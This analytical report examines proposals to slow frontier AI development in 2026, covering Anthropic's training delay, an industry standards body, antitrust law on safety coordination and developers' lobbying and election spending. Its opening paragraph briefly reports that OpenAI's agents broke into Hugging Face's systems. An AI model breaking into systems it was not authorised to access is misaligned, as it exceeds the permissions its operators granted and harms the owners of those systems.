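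In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for a slowdown because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be legally challenging without government support, a point Felstead (2026) had also raised in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

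Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably to the proposal to slow the race. Karpf was less impressed, and pointed out that the man proposing it was in the lead. Praise is also weak evidence of intentions, since a company that planned to keep racing would gain by encouraging its rivals to slow down.

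An action that puts a developer at a disadvantage is better evidence. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed its next model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

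Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably have a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued the rest of its research, so much of the progress that would have gone into the delayed model can still go into it in January.

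Gan's model gives a sense of how much the delay reduced Anthropic's chances. In the model, three equal laboratories each have a 33 per cent chance of winning the prize. If one arrives six weeks late, its chance falls to about 31 per cent. If it arrives two or three days late, its chance falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. A delay with so little effect on a laboratory's chances is easy to make voluntarily, but it also does little to slow frontier development. Anthropic made other sacrifices too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that it had moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

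A more promising measure is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day period as AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer period and limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

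Amodei thinks competition can also push developers towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" is plausible for practices like publishing risk reports, which rivals can copy without falling behind. It is much less likely to spread delays, because a company that copies a delay gives up time that a third company can use.

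### A standards body of their own

The leading developers already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research, publishes recommended practices and helps members share information about threats. But it has no power to penalise members or limit how fast they develop models. Members give up little by belonging, so the Forum's survival is weak evidence about whether an agreement to limit speed would last.

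Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan something more ambitious, an AI safety standards body. Their talks began before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

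Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies have not yet explained in their plan how the authority would enforce its rules.

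Common tests and certified auditors would help developers check on one another, which the theory suggests is valuable, but they would not change the reward for being first. An authority that could only punish companies by expelling them would also depend on customers, insurers or governments treating expelled companies differently, which none of them currently has to do.

Meta is a problem for the plan. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta did sign the White House accord two weeks later, so it does not reject every joint commitment. It may doubt that a body designed by three rivals would treat it fairly, or it may have more to gain from moving fast because it sells much less than they do. Its best model is close enough to theirs that Meta could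 take the lead if they slowed down without it.

### How small a group, and who could check it?

Even the smallest group may fail to cooperate, and each extra member makes cooperation harder. An agreement among the five leading American developers could hold only if each thought that breaking it gave them less than a one in five chance of winning permanently, and in practice the chance would have to be lower. An agreement among only the three companies planning the standards body could hold at a higher chance. But Meta and xAI could then overtake them, so the agreement has to cover all five to be worth keeping.

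An agreement among five developers would still leave out China. Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, and Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers continued at their current speed, a seven-month lead would last seven months if the five paused completely and 14 if they worked at half speed. It might last somewhat longer in practice, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distil. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. Amodei hopes that careful choices can do it sooner. They disagree about how hard alignment is, which doesn't depend on the number of developers.

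An agreement on speed would also need a way to detect secret progress, since a developer may never release the models it uses for its own research. Each developer would need to know how much computing power the others use for research, which models they use internally and when they begin large training runs. Cloud companies could confirm some of the computing figures, though Google would need a different check because it owns its data centres.

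Amodei's evaluators are the most realistic proposal for the rest, since people who work inside a company every day can notice a hidden project that an annual audit would miss. Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. For an agreement, each of the five companies would have to admit evaluators and let them warn the other four before a breach produced a lead too large to close. The evaluators would also have to avoid passing on trade secrets, or the companies would have a good reason to refuse them entry.

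## Does competition law allow developers to coordinate on safety?

US antitrust law leaves AI developers fairly free to warn one another about threats and to test one another's models. But an agreement to delay new models would probably be illegal, even if every developer sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. In 2026, AI companies asked for an exemption, senators proposed one, and four subscribers to AI services sued over a slowdown they say the companies agreed to.

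### The rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable agreements. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts will not consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves break the law whatever their motive, but if they share a delivery van, a court would ask whether customers gain or lose.

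Courts occasionally decline to apply the per se rule to agreements that limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot offer a game without agreeing on some rules. AI developers can hardly argue this, since each can build a model alone. Their better argument is that courts sometimes hesitate to condemn outright a kind of arrangement they have rarely seen, as Felstead points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

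Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concludes that courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. However, he suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a closely monitored pause in AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers.

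The ruling does not stop competitors from making safer products together. The engineers lost because they argued that competition itself was the danger. Developers that test models together can argue that customers get a better product, a benefit competition law recognises. To defend an agreement to slow down, developers have to argue that customers are better off if rivals compete less, which is much closer to the engineers' argument.

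Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that pauses by itself does not violate it. Similar behaviour by several companies is not enough either, since each may have reached the same decision independently. OpenAI's charter is a borderline case. In it, the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead suggests that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which could create an illegal agreement.

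The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an illegal agreement to slow development had made its services worth 5 per cent less than customers paid, they would have lost $850 million, and the award would be $2.55 billion. Plaintiffs can collect the full damages from any one company in the agreement.

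European law is similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers would argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', served the public, but it too would limit technical development.

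### From shared warnings to agreed delays

Sharing information about threats is the kind of cooperation with the least antitrust risk. Developers might warn one another about a new way around safeguards, or about fake accounts set up to distil their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such information in 2025. Antitrust problems arise mainly if the warnings include release dates, prices or customer details, which rivals can use to compete less hard.

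Common tests carry only slightly more legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing under a contract. If the companies notify the government of the project, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it could reveal a company's upcoming products to a rival.

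Joint standards carry more risk, because companies that write standards can use them to keep others out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who narrowly voted down approval of a plastic alternative. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the leading steel producer was not immune from antitrust liability. A 2004 law extended the rule of reason to standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would therefore need to give other developers a real say.

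Some agreements would be illegal per se even if they funded safety work. Developers could not agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for research, or agree that one company would serve businesses and another consumers.

Agreed delays are the riskiest. Both of Felstead's studies use a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions:

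- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
- Developers sign a contract with one another to pause. A court could treat this as an output limit and condemn it per se.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective, but one company's failed test would still reduce its rivals' output.
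- The law requires developers to pause. This is legal, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

The second version is the most effective one developers could set up without a law, and the riskiest for them in court. Rivals trust a pause when it comes with written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. As Felstead notes, the same features would prove to a court that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be legally safer but would give each developer little reason to believe the others had stopped.

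### The proposed exemption

Rep. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In the Senate, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a similar amendment, listed as awaiting action in the *Congressional Record* for 13 July 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. On 23 July the sponsors also introduced the proposal as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), but by early December Congress had not enacted it in either form.

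The bill would protect companies that share information or assistance on AI security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI, provided the companies first send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. The risks covered include theft of models by countries such as China, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself.

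The sponsors mostly presented the bill as a defence against Chinese distillation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, describes the bill's second part as permission to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. The bill itself also covers development and training, so it could protect an industry-wide slowdown like the one Dario Amodei proposed in September. Google was the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list of supporters.

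The protection would be weaker than it first appears. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and "for the exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct serving other ends. If five developers postponed their next training runs for six months and each saved $2 billion in computing costs, plaintiffs would argue that the saving was one of the purposes of the delay and not, as the developers would claim, a side effect. Because the exemption is a defence that companies raise after somebody sues, they might have to hand over internal documents and argue about their motives for years.

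The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreed delay, but would have to show that the delay would probably increase overall risk. An administration that feared losing the lead to China could argue this about almost any long pause.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office says the bill would not permit price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts or monopolisation. But the clause ruling these out applies only to sharing information and assistance. When developers agree to delays, customers would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test for protection. Extending the clause to cover agreed delays would be an easy improvement.

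### Opposition, and a lawsuit

AI companies also wanted more than the bill offered. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" refers to building barriers that protect a business from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" but also proposed a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

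The charge that AI developers want to coordinate on safety to protect themselves from rivals is plausible. A pause preserves the positions companies held when it began, so the leaders gain most, and a company that has already paid for its last model can keep selling it while spending less on the next. But a company seeking only protection from rivals would have little reason to admit outside evaluators or delay its own training while others continue, and Anthropic has done both. Motives are hard to tell apart in advance, which is a good reason to put strict conditions on any exemption from competition law.

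The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, began on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite the statement on pacing that employees of several developers signed in July. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

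The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition.

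The suit is at an early stage, and the court will probably first decide whether the complaint contains enough evidence of an agreement to proceed. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence, since each executive could have reached the same view independently. The private talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a standards body are more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can discuss tests and auditors without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers had already lost something. Anthropic's six-week training delay came later, and Amodei presented it as a decision the company made on its own, which the plaintiffs' argument would allow.

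Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Lawyers at every frontier developer now know that subscribers may sue within a week of a joint public statement, and that a court could read the company's messages to competitors.

### Which remedy would work?

The antitrust agencies could explain what they consider legal. The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI developers.

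A developer can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and respond in a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it will not say. A statement that it does not intend to sue is reassuring but not binding, and a refusal to say could leave the developer worse off than not asking. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, warns that reviews often take months, which is too slow when cooperation is urgent. It also considers the 1993 research act generally unsuitable, because developers need to cooperate quickly and often without a formal contract.

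Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. But official encouragement does not make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known about their scheme and tolerated it. Trump's signature on the White House accord does not exempt its signatories either. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a firmer basis. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims.

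| Remedy | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private suits | Could it cover an agreed delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Good until the agencies change them | None | Only if the agencies include it |
| Business review letter | Good, but not binding | None | Only if the department accepts the plan |
| Notice under the 1993 research act | Rule of reason applies | Actual instead of triple damages | No |
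| Exemption in the Schiff–Banks bill | Good, if companies prove their purpose, but a court could still stop a delay that would probably raise overall risk | Full, if companies prove their purpose | Yes |
| A law requiring the delay | Full | Full | Yes |

Most antitrust experts canvassed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though the most common view was to welcome guidance or business review letters instead. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and arguably barred by the engineers' case. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, because developers had shown that they would not put safety first on their own. The article does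 not give the number of respondents.

The experts' preferred remedies are probably adequate for threat information, common tests and most standards. These are likely to be legal already, so developers mainly need reassurance, which guidance can provide. But guidance cannot protect an agreed delay from lawsuits by state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. An exemption could, though developers would still choose when to stop and for how long. A law requiring a delay would let the government decide that, and would also bind a developer that refused to join. The SAFE AI bill, which would let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, is a better model for a slowdown than an exemption.

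### Do fewer firms make a cartel?

An agreement among a few firms looks more like a cartel than the same agreement among many, but how much this matters depends on what the firms agree to do.

The number of developers hardly matters when they share information about threats. A warning about fake accounts does not harm customers, whether five companies receive it or fifty. But anonymity is harder to preserve in a small group. If one of five developers anonymously reports that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability, each recipient knows that the report came from one of four rivals. It may guess which one, and so learn what that rival is about to release.

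Concentration makes it harder to be certain that a joint project on common tests is legal. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed that a joint research project was legal if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. Two of the five leading developers could work together and leave three others, but if a third joined, only two would remain. The agencies also presumed a project was legal if the participants' combined market share was no more than 20 per cent, but Anthropic and OpenAI together receive about 67 per cent of business spending on AI. Projects outside these limits could still be legal, but the agencies would examine them more closely. Courts may also take foreign capacity into account, so Chinese developers could count as competitors.

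Having few participants is a bigger problem for standards. If only three of the five large developers write the tests and certify the auditors, the other two, Meta and xAI, may have to satisfy rules their rivals designed. Including all five would solve that problem but would not protect newcomers. Anthropic could easily pay $50 million for a certification, but that cost would ruin a start-up with $100 million. A standards body with independent directors and cheaper requirements for small developers would look much less like a cartel, even with only five large members.

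Under the per se rule, an agreement between developers to hold back their models would be illegal whether it involved two developers out of forty or five out of five. If only two out of forty held back, their customers could easily switch to another supplier, and few would bother to sue. If all five leading American developers paused together, customers who wanted something better would have to wait for Chinese developers to catch up, which would take about seven months at their average lag. An agreed delay therefore does resemble a cartel, because it protects the public only if it includes the developers that customers would otherwise turn to.

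## Do dominant developers gain more power over regulators than regulators gain over them?

Leading AI developers have a lot of influence over the safety laws American legislatures write, but the federal government has more power over what developers can sell in the short term. Companies have helped weaken several bills, though their heavy spending on elections has had poor results. The Trump administration hurt Anthropic badly twice in 2026, once to punish it for keeping a safety restriction.

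### Why small groups win

The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can give them things they cannot get for themselves, such as limits on new competitors. In his view, politicians supply the rules in exchange for votes and money.

Sam Peltzman added the public to this account in 1976. In his model, a politician chooses the regulated price that wins the most support. A higher price pleases the industry and annoys its customers, so the politician stops raising it when the next increase would lose as much support as it gains. The industry therefore gets only part of what it wants, and less when customers are paying attention.

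Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organise better than large ones. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including members who paid nothing, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. A company that will receive a quarter of the benefit may pay for a campaign anyway, but a citizen who will receive a tiny fraction of it will not.

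A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry V in profit, shared equally among n firms, which spend a total of X on lobbying against it. Their chance of blocking the rule is X/(X + K), where K is what its supporters spend. An extra dollar of lobbying raises that chance by K/(X + K)², and each firm saves V/n if the campaign succeeds. Firms keep spending until an extra dollar saves a firm exactly one dollar, so

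(V/n) × K/(X + K)² = 1, which gives X = √(VK/n) − K.

The table uses a rule that would cost the industry $4 billion and supporters who spend $10 million.

| Number of firms | Total lobbying | Lobbying per firm | Chance of blocking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $90 million | $22.5 million | 90% |
| 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | 50% |
| 400 | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

The industry has the same amount at stake in every row, but only the small group fights hard for it.

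The model assumes that all the firms want the same thing. If another developer gave $80 million to the rule's supporters and the four opponents did not respond, the opponents' chance of blocking the rule would fall from 90 to 50 per cent. AI companies are divided in roughly this way.

### What developers spend on lobbying

Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and about $6 million in each of the next two quarters.

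The two start-ups with the highest AI revenue spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing much faster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.5 million, nearly triple its total a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.2 million, nearly double, according to Financial Times figures summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the third quarter, the two companies and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61 per cent on a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

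These sums are tiny for the companies but large compared with what the government has to spend on checking their work. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of the year cost less than an hour's revenue. Meta's lobbying over nine months cost nearly twice the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre.

The lobbying filings are a rough measure of influence over safety rules. They cover all of a company's lobbying in Washington, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists child safety, privacy and energy among the subjects Meta lobbied on. The filings also leave out spending on elections and publicity.

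If the formula above were complete, firms facing billions of dollars in costs would spend far more on politics than they do. Economists have puzzled over this since Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies spend so little. One plausible answer is that extra money buys little once a company has access to lawmakers, who also have to listen to voters.

Companies also influence policy in ways that no filing records. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and co-authors, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or companies' influence over which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews are evidence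 of what informed people believed in 2024, but they cannot show how often companies changed a policy.

### The 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The conflict was mostly between two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

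Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave money to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not pay for election campaigns, while Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

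The networks' most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Groups favouring safety rules spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four percentage points.

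Bores, whom Leading the Future had attacked, lost to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He was also the favourite, with $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin is not a neutral source, since he wanted stronger rules, but the attacks did not scare voters away from a candidate known for AI safety.

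The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race also failed. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported also lost.

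In the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by the political committee Leading the Future won, according to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that such committees often give small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and improves their record. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Much of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of AI money alone.

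Donors seem to be losing confidence in political spending. Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may have had an effect even in elections the committees lost. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the committees aim partly to send a signal to other politicians, who may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. Nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduced for this reason. The signal is weaker now, though, because Bores nearly won and Lasher, who holds similar views, did win.

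Peltzman's model fits these results well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. When voters care about an issue, a politician who sides with the industry loses more support than the industry's money can replace. The advantage Olson describes is greatest on subjects the public ignores, such as who chooses a developer's auditor or how a court reviews an order to suspend a model.

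### Do safety rules keep competitors out?

Critics of AI regulation worry about a different kind of capture, in which the leading developers welcome safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because legal shops competed with them. In the AI version, people worried about catastrophe are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The theory does not depend on anyone being insincere, because a rule can protect the leading developers from competition even if they asked for it out of fear.

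Economies of scale drive this effect. Suppose safety testing, audits and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.03 per cent of revenue for Anthropic, at its annual rate of $68 billion, and 10 per cent for a company with revenue of $200 million. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, the adviser Eric Miller applies this argument to Amodei's proposals, writing that a ten-person start-up cannot support the compliance frameworks that Anthropic can.

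People who doubt that safety rules protect dominant developers from competition usually point out that the laws exempt small developers. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, and a compliance cost of $20 million would be 4 per cent of that. A company trying to catch the leaders also needs billions of dollars for computing, so compliance is a small part of its costs. These rules are therefore a weak barrier to competition at the frontier.

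However, the exemptions have gaps because some duties depend only on training compute, which is getting cheaper. At $2 per chip per hour, the 29,000 chips needed for a 100-day run at the 10^26 threshold would cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Unless lawmakers raise the threshold, it will cover more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

Waiting can also hurt a start-up more than fees do. If every new model needed 60 days of government testing, a start-up with $60 million that spends $10 million a month would use up a third of its money before it could sell anything, while Anthropic could keep selling its older models. Customers may also demand things the law does not, such as a bank that refuses to buy any model without a safety certificate.

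Smaller developers were wary of the safety debate early on. Before the British AI summit of 2023, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, said that doomsday scenarios distract from immediate risks such as misinformation. That month, critics also attacked President Biden's executive order for applying its reporting rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They included Steven Sinofsky of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. The firm's founders later paid for much of Leading the Future.

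Cohere would gain from strict rules that applied only to its larger rivals but lose if those rules later spread to companies its size, so its commercial interest is unclear. The leading developers' support for regulation is equally ambiguous.

### What the leaders asked for

In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found much agreement among the plans. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis all want independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also want a single American-led body to set standards, certify developers and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. They disagree about how much power the federal government should have.

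Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving officials substantial power over developers. It compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed or order its withdrawal. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

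In the same essay, Amodei cites the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as cases in which companies grew strong enough to capture the state. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely control powerful AI alone. His proposals for companies include regulation and internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

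Dario Amodei's critics were unconvinced. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and a host of the podcast, repeated his accusation that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily meet. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

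Amodei replied on X that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's ability. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but said this was very different from having only one or a few companies. Sacks answered that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI" (DMVs license American drivers), and that models would wait in long queues for approval while China moved ahead.

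Both men were partly right. Amodei is right that exemptions remove much of the unfairness, and a company seeking only protection from competitors would not normally ask the government for power to block its own products. But an approval system causes delays, and exemptions do not help a company just above the threshold. The measures listed in Amodei's June essay also include a compute threshold but no revenue exemption.

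Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence of its intentions than any argument about motives. The essay calls for a government that can block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism, but the bill would require officials to persuade a federal court first. This looks more like an ordinary attempt by a regulated company to limit its regulator's power over it than an attempt to burden rivals. A company that wanted regulation mainly for that purpose would gain little from weakening the government's power over everyone.

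### When the state needs the company

When a government depends on a developer's model, suspending it costs roughly the daily loss from going without it times the number of days needed to replace it. A ministry that loses $2 million a day without its AI model would lose $20 million if it could switch in ten days, and $360 million if switching took 180 days. Having five developers to choose from helps only if the ministry can move its work between them quickly.

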